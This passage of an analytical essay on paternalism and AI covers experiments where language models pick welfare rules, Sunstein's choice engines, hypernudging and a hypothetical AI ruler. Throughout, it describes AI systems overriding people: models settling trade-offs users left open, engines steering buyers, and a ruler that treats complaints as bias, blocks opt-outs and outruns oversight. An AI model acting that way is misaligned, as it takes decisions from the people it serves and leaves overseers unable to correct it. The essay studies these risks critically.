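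Du repeated this with 600 sets of invented ratings and 600 sets of real film ratings in which the two rules led to different choices. When the user left the rule to the model, Claude chose the option with the highest total in 53 percent of the invented cases and 41 percent of the film cases. Qwen did so in 81 and 86 percent, and GPT in 79 and 58 percent. When Du told the models which rule to use, they got all 1,500 answers right, so lack of skill doesn't explain the differences.

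If the user didn't say who should choose the rule, the models still recommended a single option at least 93 percent of the time. If the user told the models not to decide how to trade off the two people's wishes, they almost always explained what each rule would recommend and asked which to use. They still usually made a recommendation when both people had the same favorite, so they weren't just refusing to help. These models can therefore recognize that choosing a rule is a separate decision, but they tend to make it themselves unless somebody tells them not to.

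### Failings that AI might reduce

AI systems are most likely to reduce errors in calculation. Du's models applied rules without error. The models that Li and colleagues tested picked the more likely color more consistently than people did, although their bets suggest that they also exaggerated its chances more. An AI planner could calculate the harm from a guideline under hundreds of assumptions about doctors and patients, and report which assumptions change the answer. This would make Manski and Sheshinski's advice much easier to follow.

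Software doesn't get tired either, so a patient's care needn't depend on how late in the day the planner reads her file. But software can still be inconsistent. When Du gave the models exactly the same request again, GPT changed its choice in 8 percent of cases, Qwen in 10 percent and Claude in 20 percent.

More computing power won't remove the planner's ignorance. An AI system may have better data than an official on who makes which mistakes, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem it still needs assumptions to tell mistakes from preferences. Calculation also can't settle whether to maximize total welfare or protect whoever is worst off. If the developers and users don't decide, the model's training will in effect determine the answer.

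Such biases may be harder to notice in a model than in an official, because a model can give a plausible account of someone's long-term interests without mentioning its own default view. But they are easier to test for in a model. Nobody can ask an official to decide the same case a thousand times with the options in a different order, whereas Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials. Developers could routinely compare what a model recommends for people with what it favors when the prompt mentions nobody. If the two largely overlap, people should check the model's reasoning, though the overlap wouldn't prove bias, since the model may be right.

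Users can also choose the rule themselves, as they did in Du's experiment. This is easy when two friends are choosing a film, but a planner that sets a pension default for a million workers can't ask each of them how to weigh everyone's interests. Even if it could, they would probably disagree.

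## AI advisers that steer choices, and the objection from autonomy

An AI system that only advises can leave the final decision to each user, so it doesn't need one default that suits everyone. Sunstein calls such advisers choice engines. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he argues that they could save people money and time and prevent ill health by supplying information and correcting biases. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) also considers the harm that buyers do to others and the legal safeguards that choice engines would need. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity, and connects them with Mill's and Hayek's defenses of free choice. Critics reply that a system can leave every option open and still weaken people's control over their own decisions.

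### What a choice engine does

A choice engine collects information about a person and recommends one or more options. In Sunstein's example, a laptop buyer asks for a price below $1,200, a weight below three pounds and at least eight hours of battery life, and gets a short list. A simple formula could do this, but an AI system could also draw on records of the buyer's past behavior.

Choice engines can differ in how strongly they steer people. One that only lists suitable options need not be paternalistic. Others might rank the options as good, better and best, or show a single option marked "Best For You" and reveal the rest on request. A moderately paternalistic engine would make a poor choice harder to select, for example by requiring extra clicks or asking whether the person is sure. A highly paternalistic one might block the choice, which goes beyond libertarian paternalism.

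Sunstein's main argument for personalization is that uniform policies often affect the wrong people, as the warning labels on drinks did. He cites a study by Linda Thunström in which calorie labels affected people without self-control problems more than they affected people with them. Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler found that people would pay, on average, to receive reports on their home energy use, but some would pay to avoid them. A choice engine could send the reports only to people who want them and would benefit.

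### A car for Ruth

Suppose Ruth, the 30-year-old who saves little, is choosing between a gasoline car that gets 30 miles per gallon and a hybrid that gets 50 and costs $3,000 more. She drives 12,000 miles a year. Her neighbor is considering the same two cars but drives only 7,000. Both would keep the car for ten years and pay $3 a gallon for gas.

1. The engine asks for these facts and for the features each buyer cares about.
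2. It calculates how much the hybrid saves on fuel per mile: $3 × (1/30 − 1/50), or 4 cents.
3. It multiplies this by the miles each buyer will drive in ten years and subtracts the extra price.
4. If it also counts harm to others, it adds the climate damage that the hybrid avoids. Sunstein uses $100 per ton of emissions as an illustration, which comes to about 90 cents per gallon of gasoline.
5. It ranks the cars and explains the ranking.

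| Over ten years | Ruth | Her neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel savings from the hybrid | $4,800 | $2,800 |
| Extra price of the hybrid | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Hybrid's advantage to the buyer | $1,800 | −$200 |
| Climate damage avoided | $1,440 | $840 |
| Hybrid's advantage, counting climate damage | $3,240 | $640 |

The hybrid is the better car for Ruth whether or not the engine counts climate damage, but her neighbor's ranking depends on it. Sunstein suggests that engines could count the damage by default or only on request, and that they could show buyers both rankings. Showing both matters here, because an engine that counted the damage without the neighbor knowing would present the hybrid as best for him even though choosing it would cost him $200.

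These figures don't account for timing. Ruth pays the $3,000 now and saves $480 a year. If she discounts the future at 4 percent a year, the savings are worth about $3,900 today. At 10 percent they are worth about $2,950, which makes the gasoline car slightly cheaper. Sunstein accepts that people should discount the future somewhat, because they might die and because money can earn interest. He counts only neglect beyond that as present bias. But if Ruth is paying 20 percent interest on a credit card, she has a good reason to keep the $3,000, and an engine without data on the card could wrongly classify her choice as biased.

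The engine faces a similar problem if Ruth sees all the figures and still wants the gasoline car because she likes how it drives. She may value the way it drives at more than $1,800, or she may be neglecting the savings, and her choice alone doesn't show which. The engine could accept her decision or keep trying to change her mind.

Sunstein ran a much simpler trial in 2024, when he asked ChatGPT for a mid-size car with good fuel economy. It listed seven cars that got between 29 and 52 miles per gallon, and offered to refine the list if he told it more. He thought the answer was "pretty good." But it included no prices, and ChatGPT hadn't asked how far he drove, so it could not have told Ruth and her neighbor apart.

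### Sunstein's safeguards

Sunstein identifies three dangers: an engine may be too crude, for instance if it considers only age and income; it may have its own biases; and its designers may want to exploit buyers. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it suggested showing buyers even more expensive cars first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price, and adding an unattractive third option to make the car the seller wants to sell look good. The response also included a warning about the ethics of these tactics, but a dishonest seller could ignore it.

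Sunstein wants governments to adapt consumer protection law to AI and to examine choice architecture for deception and manipulation. He also suggests restricting hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than some alternative in at least one way and better in none. A rule against dominated options would keep an engine from recommending a car that costs more than a rival, burns more fuel and has no advantages. But the engine could still recommend the hybrid to Ruth's neighbor because the dealer earns a larger commission on it, since the hybrid uses less fuel and so isn't dominated. A duty to act in the buyer's interest, like a trustee's, could prevent this. Sunstein leaves open whether the designers of choice engines have such a duty.

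### Persuasion and shaping

Even an engine with honest designers may be objectionable. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave the best-known version of this objection in a 2010 article on nudges, from which Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes at length. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's freedom depends on which options they can choose. Their autonomy depends on how much control they have over their own evaluations and deliberation.
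2. Rational persuasion, which uses facts and valid arguments, influences people through their own deliberation.
3. Shaping exploits flaws in decision-making, such as inattention or aversion to losses, to get people to choose something they don't judge to be best.
4. So shaping reduces people's autonomy even if it leaves every option open.
5. A planner therefore can't justify shaping just by showing that it benefits people and preserves their freedom.

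Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes the words "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. They think that, if the message worked, it could threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than a law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts. Drivers know about the law and decide to obey it, while viewers don't know that anyone is influencing them. So a gentle method isn't always less intrusive than an open restriction. Gingerich (2015) reports that the philosopher Jeremy Waldron also sees "an element of insult" in nudging.

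The objection applies to only some of what a choice engine might do. If it tells Ruth that the hybrid would save her 4 cents a mile, that is rational persuasion. If it suggests that she wait a day before deciding, that is what Hausman and Welch call a cooling-off period, which counteracts haste without pushing her toward either car. But if it preselects the hybrid because she rarely changes a preselected option, it is shaping her choice.

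Wording is harder to classify. The engine could tell Ruth that the hybrid would save her $1,800 or that the gasoline car would cost her $1,800 more. Both are true, but the second may have more effect because people dislike losses. Hausman and Welch accept that even a sincere argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile or air of authority, but they argue that persuasion is distinguished by its aim. This test is difficult to apply to an AI system. If developers train an engine to give advice that people accept, it may learn to emphasize losses without any developer intending it. The effect on Ruth would be the same as if someone had aimed to exploit her aversion to losses.

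The objection also leaves room for some paternalism. Hausman and Welch think the government is sometimes justified in limiting people's liberty for their own good, as with seat belt laws. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2025) defends a standard for judging when people choose badly and when a nudge could help, without relying on purified preferences. A planner who accepts both positions has to weigh the loss of autonomy against the benefit.

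### Practice in choosing

Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best is weaker against an AI system than against a distant official. An engine with access to Ruth's car and bank records may have more accurate information about her mileage and spending than she does. But it can't account for her plan to move closer to work in the spring unless she tells it. Mill's argument therefore favors an engine that asks people about their plans over one that infers everything from their past.

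Mill also argued that people develop judgment only by using it, and he compared mental and moral powers to muscles. This argument applies even if the adviser knows best, because someone who always accepts good advice may get good outcomes but little practice in deciding what matters to them.

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, builds on this argument in *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on *Liberal AI*. Its main claim is that the greatest danger of a choice engine comes from how well it works, because better advice makes it more sensible for people to defer to it. The more they defer, the less practice they get, and the further their own judgment falls behind the engine's. Because the engine also determines what counts as a bias, people may gradually adopt its standards and feel that they are becoming more rational. After years of this, they would be poorly equipped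 to notice if a new owner began using the engine to exploit them.

The Cosmos Institute's essay distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which includes deciding what to want. A choice engine could pass both of Sunstein's tests, improving welfare and preserving freedom of choice, while its users' autonomy declined. The essay also predicts that the decline would be uneven, because people who already deliberate well would use choice engines as tools, while others would hand over their judgment.

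The evidence for this mechanism comes from other activities. The essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice problems but 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. It also cites one by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools while believing the tools made them faster. The student results fit Mill's argument well, but the programmers misjudged how much the tools helped them, which is a different problem from losing a skill. Neither study followed people who took advice for years on what to buy.

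Even if choice engines weaken judgment, some decisions provide much better practice than others. Ruth buys a car every ten years and never finds out how a different car would have turned out, so she wouldn't learn much by choosing alone. She makes decisions about money, work and friends far more often, and those decisions have more to do with the kind of life she wants. If an engine chose the car, she might have more time for them. Mill's argument gives her a reason to keep making some decisions herself, but it doesn't identify which ones.

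### Hypernudges

Sunstein's model of respectful paternalism is a satellite navigation device. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses almost the same example to explain why personalized steering is worrying. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares Google Maps with a speed hump. A speed hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps gives each driver different directions, and if a driver ignores one, it works out a new route from where the driver is now. Yeung's term for steering that adapts continuously like this is "hypernudging." It uses data in three ways:

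- It changes what a person sees in response to that person's behavior and surroundings.
- It sends data back to the planner, who can store it and use it for other purposes.
- It adjusts each person's options in light of trends in the whole population.

This adaptability avoids the speed hump's bluntness, which is what Sunstein wants from personalization. But it also makes refusal less final. If Ruth opts out of an ordinary pension default, her decision settles the matter. If she rejects the hybrid, an adaptive engine can learn from her refusal and try a different argument the next day. She can keep refusing, but she may have to do so many times. If a warning about repair costs then persuades her, the engine can use it on similar buyers.

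Yeung adds that a company can hypernudge millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects only a vehicle or two at a time. She calls hypernudging extraordinarily powerful. The average effects of ordinary nudges largely disappeared after correction for publication bias, so both planners and critics should want measurements before accepting her claim. Adaptive steering may well work better than ordinary nudges, because it can drop whatever fails, but its strength probably varies as much as theirs.

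The navigation example is reassuring partly because drivers choose their own destinations. A car buyer may not have decided how much to care about comfort, cost or the climate, and an AI adviser can influence those priorities too. In Yeung's terms, the adviser would then be choosing part of the destination as well as the route.

### Unavoidable influence and delegated choices

Sunstein generally replies to such objections with the cafeteria argument that some influence is inevitable. In an abstract in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, he adds that the weather, customs and markets also nudge people, so one can object only to particular nudges. Hausman and Welch partly agree that shaping choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they think shaping someone's choice deliberately is different, because it imposes one person's will on another.

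An AI adviser has to list Ruth's cars in some order, but it could list them by price and tell her so. It doesn't have to build a profile of the phrases she finds hard to resist. So the reply justifies having some order, but not exploiting her weaknesses.

Another reply is that people may choose not to choose. If Ruth finds cars boring, she can ask an AI adviser to pick one for her, and an adviser that insisted on teaching her about engines would override her wishes. This is a good reply when she knows what she is delegating and can change her mind. It wouldn't justify steering someone who had only asked for information.

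Sunstein's own proposal makes this boundary less clear. He describes a "Keep It Simple" engine, which would give people a few options and a little information, and a "Tell Me Everything" engine. Users might pick one themselves, or the AI system might assign each user the engine it predicts they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. The system would then determine how much of the decision to leave to Ruth. She could still switch, but she might not realize she was seeing the simple version.

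### Publicity when everyone sees something different

Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes another objection, that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes and mandates, so a government that uses them gains power that citizens can't easily check. A common reply is that planners can make their nudges public. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein accept a publicity principle, which bars a government from using any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens.

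This works fairly well for Carolyn, the cafeteria director, who can put up a notice explaining that the fruit comes first for the sake of people's health. Everyone sees the same counter, so customers who object can discuss it and complain together. But publicity doesn't fully answer the objection from autonomy. If a government announced that it was flashing messages about toothbrushing, viewers could vote against the policy, but the messages would still bypass their deliberation for as long as the policy continued.

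Personalization makes publicity harder to achieve. Suppose a dealer earns a larger commission on hybrids. The dealer's engine ranks cars honestly for most buyers, but puts the hybrid first for anyone who has usually accepted the first suggestion in the past. Ruth's neighbor is one of these people. The dealer could publish three kinds of information:

- **The general rule.** The dealer might announce that the engine uses each buyer's needs and past behavior. This is true, but it would be equally true of an engine that ranked cars honestly for everyone.
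- **The reason for each recommendation.** If the neighbor learned that the hybrid came first because he tends to accept first suggestions, he could object. But the dealer has every incentive to give a more flattering reason, such as "popular with drivers like you," and he can't test it without knowing what other buyers saw.
- **Records of what the engine showed to whom.** These would reveal that low-mileage buyers saw the hybrid first only if they had a history of accepting first suggestions.

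A journalist who opened a new account to test the dealer's engine would find nothing wrong, because the account would have no history for the engine to exploit. An auditor could do better by running the engine on invented buyers who differ only in their history. So publicity can still work when everyone sees something different, but it depends on someone having access to the engine or its records. Buyers would have to trust the auditor, whereas Carolyn's customers could check her counter themselves. The auditor would also need access to a lot of personal data.

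Yeung concludes that individual notice and consent don't satisfactorily settle whether hypernudging is legitimate. When Ruth agrees to personalized advice, neither she nor the designers may know what the engine will later learn about her. Her consent is more meaningful if it covers a definite use, such as ranking cars by cost, than if it covers any use of what the engine learns.

### Guidance that people ask for

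*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that developers should design AI systems to promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing here includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. The paper recognizes that such a system could become paternalistic if it concealed its values, pushed users toward a narrow set of values and passed this off as benevolence.

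One reply to the objection from autonomy distinguishes between kinds of guidance by who sets the goals. In "consented guidance," users ask a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, such as staying healthy, whereas in "technocratic imposition" someone else defines or enforces those goals. People could choose a system that supports their long-term development or one that just follows instructions.

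This distinction would count against an engine that decides for itself that Ruth should be thriftier. It applies less clearly to the user who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. If she can cancel this instruction at ten at night, the assistant will fail her just when she wanted its help. If she can't, it will enforce her earlier judgment against her present one. Calling the earlier judgment a higher-order goal suggests that it should take priority, but she may have come to think, as Joe does, that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. The developers could let her cancel at any time but delay the effect until morning. Hunger would then have less influence on the decision, although her earlier judgment would still prevail for one evening.

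Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to be able to set goals. If Ruth voted against an assistant that encouraged saving and her community adopted it anyway, it would be guiding her with the community's consent but without her own.

### What developers have written

People already ask chatbots for advice about their lives, so AI developers have had to take positions on these questions. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) does both for Anthropic's Claude models.

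| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Models follow users' and developers' instructions within fixed limits, and people can override most other rules | Claude respects users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and may voice concerns |
| Well-being | OpenAI intends to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them | Claude gives weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests |
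| Paternalism | Models shouldn't decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society | Claude should care about users without being paternalistic or dishonest |

The two companies would probably want similar answers in most everyday cases. Suppose Ruth has decided to buy the gasoline car with an expensive loan, and asks a chatbot to write to the dealer. Askell and colleagues would want Claude to notice the loan, perhaps mention it, and then write the letter. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company's models should give critical feedback when appropriate, but should also avoid steering users with an agenda and help them make their own best decisions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and would break the rules if it stressed that the user must first justify the business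 ethically.

The companies differ more in how much they leave to the model's judgment. OpenAI regards benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one that its models should pursue independently. It worries that training models to act on its view of the social good would make the company the judge of morality for everyone. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation. They accept that this makes a model less predictable.

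Each approach leaves part of the problem of paternalism unsolved. A model that weighs Ruth's long-term flourishing against her immediate interests needs some idea of what flourishing means for her. When Fulay and colleagues had models vote for what was best for people in the long term, the votes moved toward the models' own default views. OpenAI's rules rely more on users' instructions, but most of those rules are defaults, so they guide anyone who doesn't give other instructions. OpenAI calls a default the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference, which is also a fair description of how Carolyn arranges the counter.

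Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI's commitment to put users' benefit ahead of revenue addresses Sunstein's concern about self-interested designers, but OpenAI can revise it. Sunstein wants legal safeguards because he doubts that companies will always protect consumers without them. To enforce those safeguards, a regulator would need to know what a company had trained its model to maximize, which users can't learn from the advice they receive.

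## An AI ruler that corrects citizens' mistakes

Ruth can ignore a choice engine or stop using a chatbot whose idea of flourishing doesn't suit her, but she couldn't do the same with an AI ruler, an AI system with final authority over public policy. Even a ruler that sincerely aims to make citizens better off can harm them if its welfare criterion is wrong.

A ruler like this could come to power without any legislature voting for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes politicians who increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until the politicians govern only in name. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The problem of a wrong criterion arises however the ruler comes to power.

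### Helen's savings

Helen is 35 and saves 2 percent of her pay for retirement, although her employer would add to her savings if she put in more, up to 8 percent. She spends much of the rest on flights to see her father, who is ill. The ruler judges people's welfare by how much they can spend in each year of their lives, and counts every year equally. It deals with Helen in four steps:

1. It notices a choice: Helen saves much less than most people with her income.
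2. It classifies the choice as a mistake. By its criterion she would be better off saving 8 percent, so it concludes that she has present bias.
3. It corrects the mistake by raising her contribution to 8 percent.
4. It reads the response. Helen complains, but people with present bias would complain about losing money now, so the ruler takes her complaint as confirmation.

The ruler misclassifies her choice. It may have a record of every flight, but its criterion gives no value to seeing her father while he is alive. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI assistant that tries to infer people's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto their behavior. It also warns that an assistant that goes by whatever people express will reinforce impulses they later reject. So the ruler can't solve the problem by deferring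 to every choice, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out solving it from behavior alone.

A better objective might not be enough, either. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes three sources of misalignment: an objective that fails to capture what people want, people's inability to see or check what the system is doing, and conflict over whose interests count. Removing one doesn't remove the others. If the ruler took its criterion from a survey in which most citizens wished they had saved more, the criterion might suit most people and still be wrong for Helen. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, and that the people a system affects need ways to contest its decisions. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most harmed by biased arrest data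 have the least power to correct the model.

Helen's complaint gave the ruler a chance to discover its error, but the ruler has no way to treat her complaint, thanks or silence as evidence against its criterion. If she had thanked the ruler, it would have counted the correction as a success, and it could have taken silence as agreement.

Even sincere thanks from citizens would be weak evidence that an AI ruler had helped them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be weakening people's control over their own lives. In some, Claude wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. In others, it endorsed users' beliefs that people were persecuting them. Severe cases were fewer than one in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential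 for this kind of harm.

### The case for the ruler

Helen's ruler might still do better than the government it replaced. Glaeser argued that officials care less about a citizen's welfare than the citizen does, and that companies can persuade them cheaply. An AI ruler wouldn't need votes, donations or profits, and it could tailor its decisions to each citizen. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear this kind of government, accept that it might bring less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services.

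Leaving people alone can also do serious harm. Someone who misunderstands a pension at 35 may be unable to heat their home at 75, and having been left alone won't make up for that. A government that could have prevented this cheaply needs a good reason for not having done so.

Citizens might also agree to the arrangement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a restricted version in which an AI system far more capable than any human institution governs one defined area, and human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, citizens need to be able to judge the ruler's record, but they don't need to understand its reasoning. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued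 against government by wise guardians on the grounds that no group of human beings has the necessary knowledge and virtue, but this objection might not apply to an AI ruler.

Rost considers good results the strongest argument for AI rule, but doubts that citizens could verify them. They would have to compare the ruler's record with what would have happened without the ruler. A ruler with the best understanding of the economy could anticipate and influence the statistics they used. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about. In Helen's country, official figures could correctly show that retired people had more to spend than ever, but omit the visits people had missed.

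Consent has a similar weakness. Even if Helen voted for a ruler that corrects mistakes, she may not have accepted its view of what a mistake is. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't in itself give anyone the right to rule.

### Why a nudge unit is less dangerous

A government nudge unit could use the same criterion as the ruler and encourage Helen to save 8 percent. But the law could give her the right to refuse, and a court could enforce that right against the government. Under the ruler, she can opt out only as long as the ruler lets her. *Digital Domination* (2025) discusses the republican view of liberty, which holds that people with a master are unfree even if the master never interferes, because they adapt their behavior to what the master will tolerate. Helen might start saving 5 percent, hoping to avoid 8. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler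 would dominate its citizens in this sense if they couldn't effectively contest its decisions.

A ruler with a wrong criterion of welfare will believe that people who opt out are harming themselves, so it has a reason to withdraw permission to opt out. That makes permission less secure than a right, though someone who cares only about welfare might consider them equally good if the ruler always grants permission.

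The ruler's errors also reach everyone. Nudge units usually test a policy on some people first, and other governments try different policies, so people under a policy can be compared with people who aren't. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) discusses the risk of "algorithmic monoculture," in which many people rely on the same algorithm. This can reduce overall welfare even if the algorithm makes each person's decisions, considered individually, more accurate. The ruler could run randomized trials, but if it measured the results by its own criterion, it would find that raising Helen's contribution had worked.

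Other institutions would struggle to find the error. Rost compares the ruler with a central bank. The bank may explain its decisions badly, but it still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its leaders. A weakness in one of these checks doesn't usually spread to the others. With a vastly more capable ruler, all of them would depend on overseers who could no longer judge its performance for themselves, so they would fail together. Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but they wouldn't help with reasoning too complex for people to follow. Having an official approve each decision isn't enough either. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that under time pressure, human review can become a formality, with the machine supplying both the options and the recommendation.

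If all this failed, Helen could join a protest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed their taxes, labor and military service, and because soldiers and officials could refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that relied on AI might need them even less, and might be able to predict and prevent unrest.

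Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that citizens would lose their power over the state. A benevolent ruler would also lose information. If it decided that protesters were biased or misinformed, it would try to calm them and never learn what its criterion had left out. Some protesters would be misinformed, so the ruler couldn't obey every crowd. But if it classified every protest as a mistake, citizens could not show it that it was wrong.

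### When citizens opt out

Suppose, for illustration, that raising someone's contribution makes them better off by 100 if saving little was a mistake and worse off by 100 if it wasn't. The ruler thinks that 80 percent of people who save little are making a mistake, but the true share is 40 percent.

| | Gain from correcting mistakes | Loss from wrong corrections | Net result per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
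| What the ruler expects, with no opt-outs | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| What happens, with no opt-outs | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| What happens if 90% of the wrongly corrected opt out | 40 | 6 | +34 |
| What happens if the ruler treats opting out as a mistake and blocks it | 40 | 60 | −20 |

The right to opt out turns a harmful policy into a beneficial one, although the ruler's criterion is as wrong as before. It also produces evidence. If the ruler knows that 90 percent of wrongly corrected people will opt out, it expects 18 percent of all the citizens it corrects to do so. In fact 54 percent do. It could explain this in two ways:

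- It overestimated how many people were making a mistake. If it had wrongly corrected 60 percent of them, and 90 percent of those opted out, the total would be 54 percent.
- It was right about the 80 percent, but 45 percent of the people it had rightly corrected then made another mistake by opting out. They add 36 percentage points to the 18 it expected.

If the ruler accepts the second explanation, it calculates that the policy is worth 80 × 0.55 − 2 = +42 with opt-outs and +60 without them. Even without any desire for power, it therefore blocks opt-outs to help people, and the true result falls from +34 to −20.

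The two explanations predict the same number of opt-outs, so the ruler would need other evidence to choose between them. It could follow Bernheim and check whether the people opting out had misunderstood anything. Helen could explain her pension correctly and say why she would rather spend the money on flights. But if the ruler regards her priorities themselves as the error, her explanation won't change its conclusion.

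Blocking opt-outs isn't always wrong. In general, the result per citizen is

100 × [m(1 − q) − (1 − m)(1 − r)],

where m is the share of people whose choice was a mistake, q is the share of those people who opt out, and r is the share of wrongly corrected people who opt out. If the ruler is right that m is 80 percent, and r is 90 percent, blocking is better once q exceeds 22.5 percent. This could easily happen, since many workers refuse scheduled increases in their contributions, and some of them may regret it later.

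However, the ruler can't be sure its explanation is right. If it is, blocking opt-outs gains 18 per citizen. If the other explanation is right, blocking them loses 54. The ruler should therefore block them only if it is more than 75 percent confident in its explanation. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that AI systems meant to help people flourish need epistemic humility, because people often misjudge what will make them better off, and societies revise their values. In this example, a ruler that admitted enough doubt would allow opt-outs even if it never found a better criterion.

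### Proposed limits

Other limits on the ruler don't depend on its doubts. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers how to judge welfare in an economy where AI can do much of the valuable mental work. Ruan argues that besides getting what they appear to want, people need real options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse or leave, to revise their aims, and to take part in governing the systems that shape their choices. Ruan treats some protections, including exit and appeal to a human, as minimum standards that no gain elsewhere can offset. These would forbid the ruler to block opt-outs even if it was right and blocking them would gain 18 per citizen.

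This rule also harms people who opt out by mistake. Ruan answers the charge that such a theory of welfare is itself paternalistic by arguing that satisfying people's preferences isn't neutral either, because it favors whatever institutions shaped those preferences. On this view, value judgments that citizens can see and dispute are better than ones that somebody controls in private.

The narrowest proposal lets the ruler correct only plainly inferior choices, such as paying more for identical electricity. Almost all its corrections would be right, but it couldn't help people who saved too little for any other reason. Which choices are plainly inferior also depends on what the ruler counts. If it counts only money, Helen's choice is plainly inferior too, because she is giving up employer contributions.

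Rost expects constant pressure to widen any such mandate, because a ruler that outperforms people at one task can always propose taking on another. The European Union, for example, has a weak limit on its powers. National parliaments can object that a proposed law goes beyond what the EU needs to do. If their objections reach a third of the allotted votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may keep it. Twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action in 2012. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of political support, but didn't accept the objections.

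Another proposal is to allow only reversible measures. This works well for money, which the ruler can pay back. But if Helen's father dies before the ruler reverses its policy, a refund won't give her the visits she missed. A measure that expires unless citizens renew it is safer than one that continues until they repeal it, since people may not notice what they have lost under a policy.

The ruler could instead require every worker to choose a contribution rate. Helen would choose 2 percent and keep visiting her father. If everyone else also chose as before, the result in the example would be zero, which is better than −20 but worse than the +34 from correction with opt-outs. Required choice protects people's ability to refuse, but it doesn't ensure that they understand the consequences, and the ruler still decides how the question is worded.

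None of these proposals changes the criterion itself, but citizens could change it if they were the ones who set it. Edelman and colleagues describe a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Helen might say that she considers whether she is there for people who need her. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a particular situation, and the researchers combine these judgments into a map of which values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

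A fair process can still produce a criterion that doesn't suit Helen. Someone other than the citizens may also make the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI changed parts of its rules that differed from the public's views, but rejected some proposals as too risky. That may have been sensible, but it means the participants were advising OpenAI rather than deciding the rules themselves.

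### Stewards and competing advisers

Edelman and colleagues also propose "AI value stewardship," in which an AI assistant helps one person clarify and pursue their own values. If a user says they want to be healthy, the assistant might learn that they care more about enjoying physical activity than about their test results. It would state its understanding of their values so that they could inspect and dispute it, and would check that its plans for their immediate goals didn't undermine their other values. If a steward had asked Helen what she wanted her money for, she would probably have told it about her father.

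This could prevent the ruler's mistake about Helen, but the steward still has to separate lasting values from passing wants. Joe, who values both health and small pleasures, might disagree with how it does so. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to tell reliably whether an assistant is helping someone think about their values or subtly manipulating them.

An error would do less damage if there were several such advisers and nobody had to obey them. Suppose five advisers each served a fifth of the people in the example, and one of them made the ruler's mistake. If its clients all followed its advice, they would lose 20 each, but the average loss across everyone would be 4. People could also compare its clients with those of the other advisers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a related remedy, AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can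 keep up with other AI systems.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list conditions that affect whether AI advice makes people's decisions more alike, including how many companies provide the advice, how similar their models' answers are, and how closely people follow them. Five advisers that learned from the same data might all overlook Helen's father. Competition for ratings could also make advisers worse for their users, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that may weaken their control over their lives.

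### Limits that the ruler could remove

A ruler with final authority over public policy can repeal any limit that is itself a public policy. It could also leave a limit in force and get around it.

| Limit | How the ruler could get around it | What could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
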